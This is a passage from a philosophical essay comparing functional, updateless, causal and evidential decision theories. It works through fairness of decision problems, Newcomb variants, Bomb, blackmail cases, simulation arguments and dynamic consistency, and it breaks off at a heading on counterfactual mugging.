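He leaves open whether theories like FDT may use the argument. UDT is in a different position because it does take the 400 into account. Always announcing "Up" has a prior expected value of 127, compared with 42 for announcing "Up" on heads and "Down" on tails, and 14 and 11 for the other two policies. A UDT agent announces "Up" on tails in the original game and "Down" if the 400 becomes 50, so she earns the higher average in both games.

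In 2019, Ian Wells published another game in which EDT agents do worse. They pay in the first round to restrict their options in the second, because they expect to choose badly there. Ahmed objected that EDT and CDT agents don't start from equivalent positions in this game, since each knows which theory she will use later. Weatherson replies that they don't in Newcomb's problem either, since the CDT agent believes that the opaque box is empty and the EDT agent believes that it is full. If such a difference makes the comparison unfair, the argument from winnings fails in Newcomb's problem too.

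### Fair problems

FDT and UDT agents don't earn the most in every problem, since somebody could pay a million dollars to everyone who follows CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to *fair problems*, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that dilemma. They know of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the outcome doesn't depend on why the agent takes one box.

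Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness exactly. In one of their examples, someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, but an FDT agent always receives it, while a CDT agent may escape. They would like to compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of herself, but they don't know how to find the matching game in general.

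More problems also count as fair when the theory being tested is updateless. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, a problem is fair to an updateful follower of timeless decision theory if her payoff depends only on what she does given the observations she actually makes. For an updateless agent, the payoff may depend on what she would do given any observation. Newcomb's problem with an opaque box is fair in the narrower sense, because the agent has only one epistemic state. Transparent boxes under rule B are fair only in the wider sense, because whether the agent sees the million depends on what she would have done if the box had been empty. A draft of the FDT paper, which Schwarz reviewed for a journal, included "actual and counterfactual" behaviour in its definition of fairness.

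In the wider class, where payoffs depend only on the agent's policy, UDT is guaranteed to do best by prior expected value. A policy's prior expected value is the same whoever follows it and for whatever reason, and UDT picks the policy with the highest value, so no agent with the same prior can do better. But this follows directly from how we have defined UDT and fairness, so it can't show that prior expected value is the right measure.

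Schwarz objects that no neutral definition of fairness makes FDT the winner. He asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" on the agent's behaviour. If it is enough that her behaviour is evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT, and evidential decision theorists will call this the right standard. If her behaviour has to make a difference to the outcome, causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because her payoff also depends on a box's contents, which she can't control. Schwarz accepts that on one reading FDT agents earn more in many fair problems over the long run, but he thinks this reading has been tailored to FDT.

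Schwarz's own test is to put agents with different theories into the same situation, however they got there, and see who leaves with more. Anyone who sees a full transparent box gets $1,000 more by following CDT. He thinks this is a better test than average success in a population, though he concedes that he can't prove it to someone who disagrees.

He also describes a case in which FDT agents do badly although nobody is trying to punish them. A man is deciding whether to have a child, and he knows that having one would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under FDT he therefore has the child, and he ends up with a much worse life than a CDT agent, who stays childless.

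A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that the two men don't face the same problem. The CDT agent can be childless and happy, but for the FDT agent being childless goes together with never having been born. Two-boxers make the same excuse for CDT in Newcomb's problem when they say that their agent did badly because he had worse options. Someone who rejects the excuse there needs a special reason to accept it here on behalf of FDT.

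### A predictor that pays two-boxers

Bentham's Bulldog describes a case in which two-boxers end up richer. A predictor forecasts what an agent would do in Newcomb's problem, then hands her a box that contains a million dollars if she would two-box and nothing if she would one-box. Yudkowsky and Soares had already conceded that a case like this is possible, but they set it aside because it punishes an agent for what she does in a different problem. Bentham's Bulldog answers that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, since it too makes the money depend on what the agent would choose in a decision problem.

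The two cases are less alike than this suggests. Newcomb's predictor responds to the choice the agent is making now, while the mirror predictor responds to a choice she may never have to make. But anyone who adopts the wider definition of fairness can't easily use this difference, because being offered Newcomb's boxes is a possible observation, and the mirror predictor pays according to how the agent would respond to it. To exclude the mirror case, a defender of UDT would have to explain why seeing an empty box belongs to "the dilemma at hand" under rule B when hearing a different offer does not.

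*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply from July 2026, excludes the mirror case by requiring that the agent know everything about her situation in advance, including which simulations of her a predictor might run. The predictor may look only at what she does, not at her theory. Its version of the mirror case, "Newcomb's Revenge," adds a visible $1,000 that the agent can also take. An FDT agent who knows she faces a mirror predictor two-boxes in the simulation, and the real agent then collects $1,001,000. She loses only if the simulated agent wrongly believes that she is in the ordinary problem.

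If we allow that kind of deception, we can also construct the opposite case, "Newcomb's Apology", in which the predictor pays a million dollars to agents who would one-box in Newcomb's problem.

| Problem | FDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge, simulation deceived | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology, simulation deceived | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

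If Revenge and Apology have equal weight, they cancel out, and only Newcomb's problem still separates the two theories. Predictors that pay people outright for following CDT or for following FDT cancel out in the same way.

The natural opposite of Newcomb's problem does not cancel FDT's advantage in the original. In this version, the predictor fills the opaque box if it forecasts *two*-boxing in the problem at hand, so FDT and CDT agents both two-box and get $1,001,000. As a commenter on the reply observes, FDT agents stop one-boxing when it is obviously a bad idea. This is the best point on FDT's side of the exchange. FDT agents adapt to whatever the predictor rewards, provided they know about it, while CDT agents take both boxes either way.

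The rules are more doubtful. Another commenter proposes a different definition of fairness, on which Newcomb's problem is unfair because it penalises people for choosing the act with the best effects. A third argues that the rules remove the difference between the theories, because a CDT agent who knows that she may be the simulation one-boxes too. As before, this argument holds only if the simulated agent cares how much the real one gets. But if she doesn't care, the FDT agent's defence against Newcomb's Revenge is also doubtful, because it relied on the simulated agent two-boxing in order to make the real one rich.

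Giving the problems equal weight is a further assumption. In the discussion below the reply, a defender of the rules imagines a Newcomb problem played for $1 and $1,000 alongside a Revenge problem played for $1 million and $1 billion. An FDT agent who hears the offer for the small game might be a simulation inside the large one, so she two-boxes. The defender accepts that FDT then has no answer to the small game by itself. Someone first has to specify which problems are possible and how much weight each one gets.

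A UDT agent has these weights in her prior. Suppose that both predictors are infallible. A policy of one-boxing when offered Newcomb's boxes gains her $999,000 if she meets the ordinary predictor and loses her $1,000,000 if she meets a mirror predictor that deceives its simulation. She therefore one-boxes only if her prior makes meeting the ordinary predictor at least slightly more likely than meeting such a mirror predictor. Otherwise, she takes both boxes even when she faces the ordinary predictor and has excellent evidence of it. People who say that UDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem are assuming that mirror predictors are rare.

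### Letting the theories compete

One could also let the theories compete and see which spreads, instead of choosing the weights by hand. Topper (2020) does this in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, where FDT competes directly against other theories. Topper also reports that FDT performs well on classical game theory problems, and takes this as a sign that its potential advantage is robust. He starts from the view that we ought to adopt whichever theory best maximises expected utility. A two-boxer who thinks that some environments reward irrational people won't accept that the theory that spreads is the rational one.

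The result of such a competition also depends on who meets whom and what they know about each other. Suppose, in a model simpler than any serious one, that FDT and CDT agents meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let x be the share of FDT agents in the population.

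If the players can recognise each other's theory, FDT agents cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. If x is the share of FDT agents in the population, they average 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x, while CDT agents get 1, so FDT spreads.

If the players can't recognise each other, an FDT agent has to choose one act for all opponents. When a fraction x of the population follows FDT, cooperating is worth 2x to her and defecting is worth 1, because the other FDT agents will choose the same act. She therefore cooperates if x is more than half. But then a CDT agent, who defects, averages 3x + (1 − x) = 1 + 2x. With 80% FDT agents, CDT agents average 2.6 and FDT agents average 1.6. CDT therefore spreads until FDT agents are down to half of the population, after which everyone defects and gets 1.

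Nobody in this second population rewards or punishes agents for their decision theory as such. A population of only FDT agents would still be better off than one of only CDT agents, with 2 each instead of 1. But parents who wanted the best for their daughter would hope that she followed CDT and everybody else followed FDT.

Schwarz adds that evolution could produce cooperation without changing anyone's decision theory. In his version of the twin case, two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A CDT agent who cares only about herself confesses. If she cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own, she tries to minimize their total years in prison. If her twin is silent, that total is 2 years if she stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If her twin confesses, it is 10 either way.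 So she stays silent. Schwarz thinks that someone designing a successful agent for a world like ours would do well to build a CDT agent who cares about other people. She would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but hardly anyone faces that. So even if cooperative agents win an evolutionary contest, we can't conclude from this whether they won because of their decision theory or because of their preferences.

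### What counts as winning

People on both sides mostly agree that a million dollars is better than a thousand, and that getting home is better than dying in the desert. One commenter on the symmetry reply is baffled that anyone could accept this and still defend the theory whose followers die. Another answers that it depends on whether we are looking at the outcome of a single decision or of running a certain algorithm across many situations.

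Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that an appeal to winning can't settle the choice between CDT, EDT and their newer rivals. They say they have often heard that we can choose by seeing which theory gets the most utility. They think every precise definition of "winning" either is so permissive that a very wide range of beliefs and decisions counts as rational, or sets a goal that, without substantive further assumptions, has nothing to do with what we ultimately want.

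Both faults appear in Newcomb's problem. "Try to get as much money as you can" is too permissive, because EDT, CDT and UDT agents all do this by their own standards. "Follow the policy with the highest prior expected value" selects one theory, but someone looking at two full boxes wants money, and she can get $1,000 more by ignoring that advice. She needs another reason to care about an average that includes situations she now knows she isn't in. Clifton and DiGiovanni think such reasons must come partly from principles we accept on grounds other than their success, as many people accept Occam's razor.

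## The objection from other epistemic states

An agent who sees that the large box is full knows she isn't in the situation where it is empty, yet UDT ranks her options by an average over both situations. Critics object that a high average doesn't show she would be better off leaving the $1,000. Most of them direct the objection at FDT, but it applies equally to UDT.

### The argument in premises

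Take an agent who sees the million under rule A, so that the predictor fills the large box if it forecasts that she would one-box on seeing it full. The objection has four premises:

1. A policy's prior expected value is a sum over epistemic states, in which each payoff counts in proportion to how probable the policy makes that state.
2. A policy of one-boxing on a full box does better than a policy of two-boxing only because it makes a full box more probable.
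3. For an agent who sees the full box, the state is settled.
4. Whether an act is advantageous depends only on the outcomes that are still open when the agent performs it.

If all four hold, the policy's high prior expected value doesn't show that one-boxing is advantageous for her.

With two epistemic states, the sum is

W(π) = Pr(full | π) · v(full, π) + Pr(empty | π) · v(empty, π)

where v(full, π) is what the agent receives if the box is full and she follows π. For the conformist, who takes one box if the large one is full and both if it is empty, v is $1,000,000 in the full state and $1,000 in the empty state. For someone who always two-boxes, the figures are $1,001,000 and $1,000. The conformist never does better in either state. She leads by $979,010 because her policy gives the full state a weight of 99% instead of 1%.

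Defenders of UDT accept this arithmetic, so the dispute is about what "settled" and "open" mean. A causal decision theorist counts a state as settled if nothing the agent does can affect it. On that reading, the contents of an opaque box are settled too, and the objection becomes the old argument for two-boxing. An evidential decision theorist can count a state as settled only once the agent knows what it is. The objection then applies when the boxes are transparent but not when the large box is opaque.

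The evidential reading fits the theory in DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). The paper's updateful EDT agent considers what her decision indicates about things it doesn't cause, but she ignores any possibility that her evidence has ruled out. DiGiovanni gives the example of a coin that has already landed. The world in which it landed the other way had equal weight beforehand, but now it "simply doesn't exist".

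DiGiovanni doesn't apply this to Newcomb's problem, but doing so is straightforward. If the box is opaque, the agent doesn't know whether it contains the million, so her choice is evidence about its contents and she one-boxes. Once she sees the million, her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, and she takes both boxes. She can therefore accept all four premises and still one-box in the standard problem. DiGiovanni's version of the objection is a reason not to go from EDT to UDT.

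### Blackmail

Schwarz tests the idea on an agent who has done something that would ruin her if it became public. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and he picks his victims accordingly. The agent is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone later.

CDT and EDT agents pay the dollar. According to Schwarz, FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. He asks how that could be relevant to somebody who *is* being blackmailed, since for them not being blackmailed "isn't on the table".

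Schwarz also points out that, oddly, FDT recommends refusing blackmail because of the advantage in situations where nobody blackmails the agent, even though she never refuses anything in those situations. A defender of UDT can answer that the theory evaluates policies, and that an agent can have a policy of refusing even if nobody ever blackmails her. But an agent who is already being blackmailed still needs a reason to carry out the policy.

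One of Schwarz's readers objected that FDT doesn't always refuse, since the answer depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose that ruin would cost the agent $100,000 and that the blackmailer approaches 99% of the people who would pay. A policy of paying then costs 99 cents on average. If he also approaches a fraction e of the people who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs e × $100,000. UDT therefore recommends refusing only when

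e < 0.99 / 100,000, or about 1 in 101,000.

A blackmailer who wrongly approaches 1% of refusers is far too inaccurate for a UDT agent to refuse. Refusing him costs $1,000 on average, while paying him costs a dollar. Schwarz conceded that FDT may recommend paying in some versions of the case. But his objection requires only one possible blackmailer who is accurate enough, because a UDT agent who meets that blackmailer accepts ruin to save a dollar.

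### Bomb

The best-known case of this kind is Bomb, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. It put the bomb in Left if it predicted Right, and left the box empty if it predicted Left. Its error rate was one in 10²⁴. It left a note saying that it had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

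CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. MacAskill argues that an FDT agent takes Left, because if her algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too and there would be no bomb. He thinks this breaks a principle that any plausible decision theory should respect:

**Guaranteed Payoffs** is the principle that an agent who is certain what state she is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most.

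The principle applies the objection's last premise to a case with no uncertainty. The two standard theories, CDT and EDT, both obey it, so it doesn't favour one over the other. Some philosophers hold that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that one could write a similar principle for near-certainty.

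UDT's recommendation depends on how bad burning to death is. Let D be the sum of money whose loss would be equally bad for the agent. If her policy is to take Left on seeing the bomb, the predictor plants one only by mistake, and the policy has an expected cost of D × 10⁻²⁴. If her policy is to take Right, she almost certainly pays $100. UDT therefore takes the box with the bomb whenever

D × 10⁻²⁴ < $100, that is, when D is less than 10²⁶ dollars.

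The world produces roughly 10¹⁴ dollars' worth of goods and services a year, so the limit is about a trillion years of output. Hardly anyone values her own life enough to stop UDT from recommending Left.

One commenter on MacAskill's essay suspects that the case relies on people's trouble with tiny probabilities. The commenter says most people wouldn't press a button that paid them $100 but carried the same tiny risk of burning them to death, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, taking Left on seeing the fine has a prior expected cost of $10, compared with $99 for taking Right. A UDT agent who sees the fine in Left therefore takes Left and loses $1,000, when she could have paid $100. This is much less shocking, but the objection still applies, because none of its premises involves the size of the loss.

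### What the simulated agent sees

MacAskill doesn't specify what the predictor showed the simulated agent, and UDT's recommendation depends on this. Suppose the simulated agent found Left empty. She would take it, so the predictor would leave the real Left box empty, and a real bomb would mean that the predictor had made one of its rare mistakes. In that case, what the agent does on seeing a bomb has no influence on whether there is one.

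| What the simulated agent finds in Left | Prior cost of taking Left on seeing a bomb | Prior cost of taking Right on seeing a bomb | UDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb | D × 10⁻²⁴ | $100 | Left, if D is below 10²⁶ dollars |
| Nothing | D × 10⁻²⁴ | $100 × 10⁻²⁴ | Right, if D is above $100 |

Another problem is that an agent might decide to do the opposite of whatever the note announces, and then no predictor could leave a truthful note every time and also be nearly always right. In the discussion of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025), one commenter points out that the agent might find no note, a note announcing Left or a note announcing Right, so she has eight policies to compare instead of two. The commenter concludes that FDT recommends Right on most assumptions about how often notes appear and how often they are true.

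MacAskill's description is therefore incomplete, and a defender of UDT may fairly ask for the missing details. But a critic can supply them by stipulating that the simulated agent sees the same bomb and note, in which case UDT does recommend Left.

Bentham's Bulldog gives a case that needs no note and no astronomical odds. Everyone is in a deep sleep. A predictor simulates the agent and wakes her only if it forecasts that, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. The predictor is right 99.9% of the time. If waking is worth V to her and losing the leg reduces that value by L, a policy of cutting is worth 0.999 × (V − L), and a policy of not cutting is worth 0.001 × V. Cutting is the better policy as long as L is less than about 99.9% of V, so in that case a UDT agent cuts off her leg after thirty years awake.

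A reader of Schwarz's blog proposed a milder example, which Schwarz restated. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday. On Friday she asks for $9 back, though she can neither take it nor harm him. She convinces him that on Monday she worked out what FDT would recommend in his position, and would have given him only $10 if the answer had been to keep the money. Fred ends up with $11 under a policy of returning the $9 and $10 under a policy of keeping it. If he follows FDT, he hands over the $9, even though he can see $20 in his wallet.

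In these two cases the agent makes her sacrifice in the situation her policy normally leads to, whereas in Bomb she makes it in a situation her policy almost always prevents.

### Whether the agent might be the simulation

One way to resist the objection is to deny that the state is settled. If the predictor simulates the agent, the simulated agent sees what the real one sees, so the agent may not know which of them she is.

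*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* illustrates this with an agent who wakes in one of two identical rooms after a fair coin toss and can't tell which room she is in. She is offered a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking it is worth $4,950 on average. Asking her whether she should take the box if the coin landed tails is no use, because she doesn't know how it landed. The post says MacAskill makes the same mistake when he describes the FDT agent as taking Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn. She doesn't know that she will burn, because she may be the simulation, in which case she takes Left and nobody burns.

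Under rule A, as Dawn Drescher argued, this uncertainty can lead even a CDT agent to one-box on a full box, and she needs very little of it. If c is her credence that she is the simulation, and she expects the real agent to take both boxes anyway, she one-boxes when

c × $1,000,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000, that is, when c is above about 1 in 1,000.

Since she still updates on what she sees, the simulation reply, where it works, defends one-boxing on a full box without defending UDT.

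It works less well in Bomb. Suppose that burning is as bad for the agent as losing $10 million, and that she divides her credence evenly among all the agents who see what she sees. If she expects to take Right, the simulated agent and the real agent both see a bomb, so she gives a credence of one half to being the real one. Taking Left would save the real agent $100 if she is the simulation, but would leave her $9,999,900 worse off if she is real, so she takes Right. If she expects to take Left, the real agent almost never sees a bomb, so an agent who sees one is almost certainly the simulation, and she takes Left.

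The agent's expectation confirms itself either way. A commenter on MacAskill's essay argues that she should take Left because she is "almost certainly a simulation". But that is true only if she is already disposed to take Left, so it can't be her reason for taking it.

Bentham's Bulldog rejects this whole line of reply. The agent knows that she is conscious, and we can stipulate that the simulation isn't, so she knows that she is real. A commenter on MacAskill's essay suggests that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious mind is itself conscious, but philosophers dispute this. One could also reply that an unconscious simulation would go through the same steps, output "I am conscious, so I am real", and take both boxes, so the predictor would leave the large box empty. But the critic already accepts that this reasoning leads to empty boxes, and denies that this gives someone whose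 box is full a reason to take only that box.

The other ground is self-interest. As with the opaque box, a selfish simulation has no reason to make the real agent rich. In Bomb, a selfish agent can reason that Left will kill her if she is real, and that her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, because the simulation will end as soon as she chooses. She should then take Right, whatever her credence that she is the simulation.

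UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness. A commenter on the same essay explains that its utility function ranks whole histories of the world, and nothing in a history marks which of two identical agents is "me", so a UDT agent has to care about her copies. The commenter considers this a real limitation if the theory is meant for humans, who plausibly do have such selfish values. Another commenter replies that even a selfish person would have wanted to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The first admits having no answer to someone who says that she made no such commitment and so may rationally take Right.

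A simpler objection to the simulation reply is that the predictor in Bomb could make its forecast by carefully analysing the agent's brain, without running anything that could mistake itself for her. A commenter on the August 2025 post raises this version and finds that FDT still seems to recommend Left, although the agent now has little reason to think that she is simulated. UDT's advice doesn't change either, since its formula uses only the accuracy of the prediction and what the prediction depends on. So the agent's uncertainty about who she is can't justify that advice in general.

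### Whether her choice could make the situation inconsistent

Soares has another argument that the state isn't settled, and this one doesn't require the agent to be running on the predictor's computer. He makes it in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent.

Soares begins with an agent who may take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray strikes her brain and reverses her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 hospital visit. She has learned that she takes the $100 if and only if a ray has struck her. An EDT agent takes the $1, because taking the $100 would be a sign that she was about to lose $900 overall, so the description is consistent for her. A CDT agent takes the $100 without having been struck, which contradicts what she supposedly learned about herself.

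Soares concludes from this that an agent who chooses by an algorithm makes every outcome impossible except the ones that fit what the algorithm returns, and that the point of a good algorithm is to make the bad outcomes impossible. If the predictor under rule A never errs, nobody who would take both boxes ever sees a full box. An agent who sees a full box and is tempted to take both can reason that, if she did, the situation she seems to be in would never have occurred.

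Soares develops the argument with a case called XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter if she has no termites and will pay $1,000 on receiving it, or if she has termites and won't pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

The homeowner receives a letter only when her house is sound if she is someone who pays, and only when it is infested if she refuses. Her policy determines when a letter comes but has no effect on the termites. With a 1% chance of termites, the expected cost of a policy of paying is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $10,990, compared with $10,000 for refusing. FDT and CDT agents refuse. An EDT agent who has read the letter pays, since paying is excellent evidence that she has no termites.

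DiGiovanni accepts this result. Once a perfect predictor's letter has arrived, the homeowner cannot refuse to pay and then find the house sound, though DiGiovanni adds that an EDT agent can commit beforehand not to pay. The case is awkward for anyone who states the objection to UDT in evidential terms. The homeowner doesn't know whether she has termites, so on the evidential reading that question is still open, and she pays $1,000 for evidence that the house is sound. If she treated the termites as settled because she can't affect them, she would keep the money, but she would also have to treat the contents of the opaque box as settled and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

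The correspondent suspected that refusing is the best strategy at the outset, but that paying is best once the letter has come. Soares replies that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked", and that the homeowner should think of herself as not yet knowing whether her situation is contradictory. To forecast what she will do, the predictor has to consider situations that may turn out to be impossible, and how she would act in them affects how it treats her in reality.

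The obvious difficulty is that real predictors make mistakes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, seeing a full box and taking both is not contradictory, since this happens to 1% of the people who would do it. A reader told Schwarz that nearly all situations where FDT does worse than CDT are logically impossible. Schwarz answered that he had meant all his cases to allow for error, and Bomb also allows for it.

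Soares points out that XOR blackmail works just as well with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. But with such a predictor, the argument has to be that a good algorithm makes bad outcomes *unlikely*, and this doesn't show that the state is unsettled. Someone who has checked her lottery ticket and found that it won has no reason to act as if she had probably lost.

Even with an infallible predictor, the contradiction proves less than Soares needs. An agent who is really looking at a full box can infer that she won't take both boxes, but not that the million would vanish if she tried. Soares himself says that contradictions arise only in the hypothetical situations a predictor considers, never in the real world. So the agent has reason to treat her situation as possibly contradictory only if she might be in one of those hypotheticals.

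Another defender of FDT replies to Schwarz's Blackmail that the person facing the blackmailer might be merely hypothetical, and that whether she is depends on whether she pays. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical. He could see what the defender probably meant, but found no argument that it was relevant to a rational choice.

### Whether the choice is part of a larger problem

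Demski grants that the bomb is in the box but rejects the idea that only the outcomes still open to the agent count. In his comments on MacAskill's essay, he proposes that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite procedure that would predictably put agents into it. He calls this procedure the problem's *construction*. It gives every outcome a probability, including those in which the agent never reaches the scene described, and he thinks we should judge her by how well she does across all of them.

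For Bomb, the construction begins before the predictor makes its forecast. Judged from that point, an agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb nearly always saves $100. If MacAskill had said only that Left is fatal and Right costs $100, with no predictor or error rate, CDT and EDT would treat the decision as the same, while Demski would call it radically different. A UDT agent would take Right in this simpler case, because no other situation would depend on her choice.

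Demski compares the critics to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and complains that it was irrational to place it. We judge a bet by the odds when it was placed, so one unlucky result doesn't show that the bet was irrational.

But the gambler placed her bet before she knew the result, and the agent in front of the bomb chooses afterwards. Another comment on the same essay offers a closer comparison, in which a good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin. If the agent calls correctly, she may demand $2, and the predictor pays if it forecasts that she would have paid $1 after calling wrongly. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1, or 50 cents. Suppose she has called wrongly and could back out at no further cost. Under Guaranteed Payoffs she should back out, and under UDT she should pay. The good odds explain why she would want the bet, but they don't settle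 whether she should hand over the dollar after losing.

The comparison with an unlucky gambler fits Bomb better than it fits the full transparent box, where the conformist has come out ahead. She sees the million 99% of the time. Similarly, if a sleeper would cut off her leg on waking, the predictor wakes her 99.9% of the time. Neither agent is in a rare losing case. Both have already received the benefit the policy was meant to secure, and UDT still tells the first to leave the thousand dollars and the second to cut off her leg.

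Demski's rule also requires a single correct construction. In Bomb, changing only what the predictor showed the simulated agent reverses whether the rule recommends Left or Right. An agent facing the boxes may not know which procedure put her there. She could assign probabilities to the possible procedures, but her decision would then depend on those probabilities, and a critic will ask why they should matter more to her than the bomb.

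### Predictors as players

Game theorists have long studied choices that look foolish when made but benefit the chooser because other people expect them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who would reject anything below $4 gets $4 from a proposer who knows this, while a responder who would accept anything may be offered $1. The first responder's policy occasionally loses her a dollar, when a proposer misjudges her and offers $1, which she rejects.

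Bomb can be retold in the same way, with the predictor as an extortionist who encrypts companies' files. A company can pay $100 to recover its data, which corresponds to taking Right, or refuse and suffer a large loss, which corresponds to taking Left. A refusal also harms the extortionist, for example by wasting the attack or attracting the police, so it predicts each company's response and attacks only those it expects to pay. A company that would refuse is attacked only in the very rare case that the extortionist misjudges it, and it then refuses and loses its data.

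The retelling adds a motive that Bomb's predictor didn't have, but the agent's payoffs have the same structure. It also separates predictors that forecast what the agent *will* do, as in the standard Newcomb problem, from those that respond to what she *would* do in a situation that may never arise. The second kind behaves like an opponent who reacts to a threat, so it is less surprising that the best policy sometimes includes an act that harms her.

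This makes UDT's advice more familiar but doesn't show that the costly act is rational. Subgame perfection, the requirement that rules out Alice's threat to hunt down the thief, also rules out turning down the $1. For problems that can be drawn as a single player's game tree, Demski describes UDT as what remains when one drops this requirement. A critic can accept that description and still say that a rational agent should keep the requirement.

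### Where the neutral premises run out

Applying Guaranteed Payoffs to Parfit's hitchhiker shows that it isn't a neutral principle. Once the hitchhiker is safely in the city, he knows his situation and what each act would bring him, so the principle implies that he should keep his money. Several commenters on MacAskill's essay treat this as a refutation of the principle. Readers who think the hitchhiker should pay have to reject it, unless they think that gratitude or his promise makes paying better for him even after he reaches the city. Readers who accept the principle still can't use it as independent support for the claim that only open outcomes count, because it is a special case of that claim.

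UDT's defenders have the same problem with optimality. Demski correctly says that taking Left is optimal by the probabilities that define Bomb, but he is measuring by prior expected value. The objection is that this is the wrong measure for someone who can see the bomb. He says his main aim is to show that this standard makes sense, even to readers who reject it.

Writers on both sides are fairly open about the limits of their arguments. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay the blackmailer his dollar, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be irrational to pay. Schwarz says that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. Soares concedes that no argument would persuade a true CDT agent to use another theory in problems that began in her past. He addresses his case to people who haven't settled on a theory and can weigh each one against their intuitions about which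 acts are good. DiGiovanni sees no motivation for deciding as if one still lacked the evidence, and finds it intuitively compelling to maximise expected value by one's updated beliefs. But if someone holds as a bedrock principle that decisions should be optimal by some prior, DiGiovanni can't call them wrong.

The objection succeeds against one common argument for UDT, which infers that following a policy is advantageous in a particular state because the policy has a high prior expected value. A critic who concludes that the agent should take the $1,000 also needs the premise that only outcomes that are still open matter, which a defender of UDT will reject. The defender still needs a reason for the agent to follow the policy and leave the $1,000 now that she can see the million.

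## Whether a plan made beforehand binds the agent afterwards

A defender of UDT can grant that the agent sees the million, that taking both boxes would pay her $1,000 more, and that nothing she does now will change their contents. The defender holds that the agent should still leave the small box because, before the prediction, she would have wanted to commit herself to leaving it. This reasoning comes naturally to people. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class were evidential decision theorists. They favoured one-boxing because committing to it would make the million likely, and after discussion many of them agreed that the same reasoning supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent.

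### The argument from dynamic consistency

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before the forecast, any agent who could bind herself to one-boxing would do so.
2. If she would have bound herself to one act but chooses another when the time comes, she is dynamically inconsistent.
3. A rational agent is never dynamically inconsistent.
4. So a rational agent one-boxes, whether or not she ever had the chance to bind herself.

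Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, because before the forecast even a CDT agent would commit to taking only one box. Yudkowsky adds that she would still wish afterwards she could take both.

The wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* calls an agent dynamically inconsistent if, given the chance to commit early, she would sometimes strictly prefer a different choice from the one she would make in the moment. It gives the example of someone who is indifferent between $100 in one week and $200 in two weeks, but much prefers $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. Her preferences change only because the dates get closer, which looks like a fault.

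CDT and EDT agents at the transparent boxes depart from the plan they would have made beforehand for exactly what they now see. Their defenders therefore can't excuse the change by saying that the agents have learned something. A commuter who plans to follow the weather forecast also learns something when she hears it, but she never wants to depart from her plan, because it already covers both forecasts.

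Dynamic inconsistency can leave an agent worse off even without a predictor. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, within two minutes. The pieces are worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Accepting any single piece never changes whether the total number she accepts is finite or infinite, so she should accept each piece according to both CDT and EDT. She then ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the hundredth piece, she would get almost the whole apple and avoid the loss.

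Arntzenius and his colleagues blame Eve's result on her inability to bind herself rather than on her decision theory. Meacham rejects this defense, arguing that a problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem, and that her success there doesn't make the theory's advice any better in the original one.

Meacham's point also counts against the argument for one-boxing. The disputed step in that argument is the inference that an agent should act as if she were bound because binding herself would have been good. If the two problems are different, this doesn't follow, even if she should bind herself when she can.

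### Counterfactual mugging

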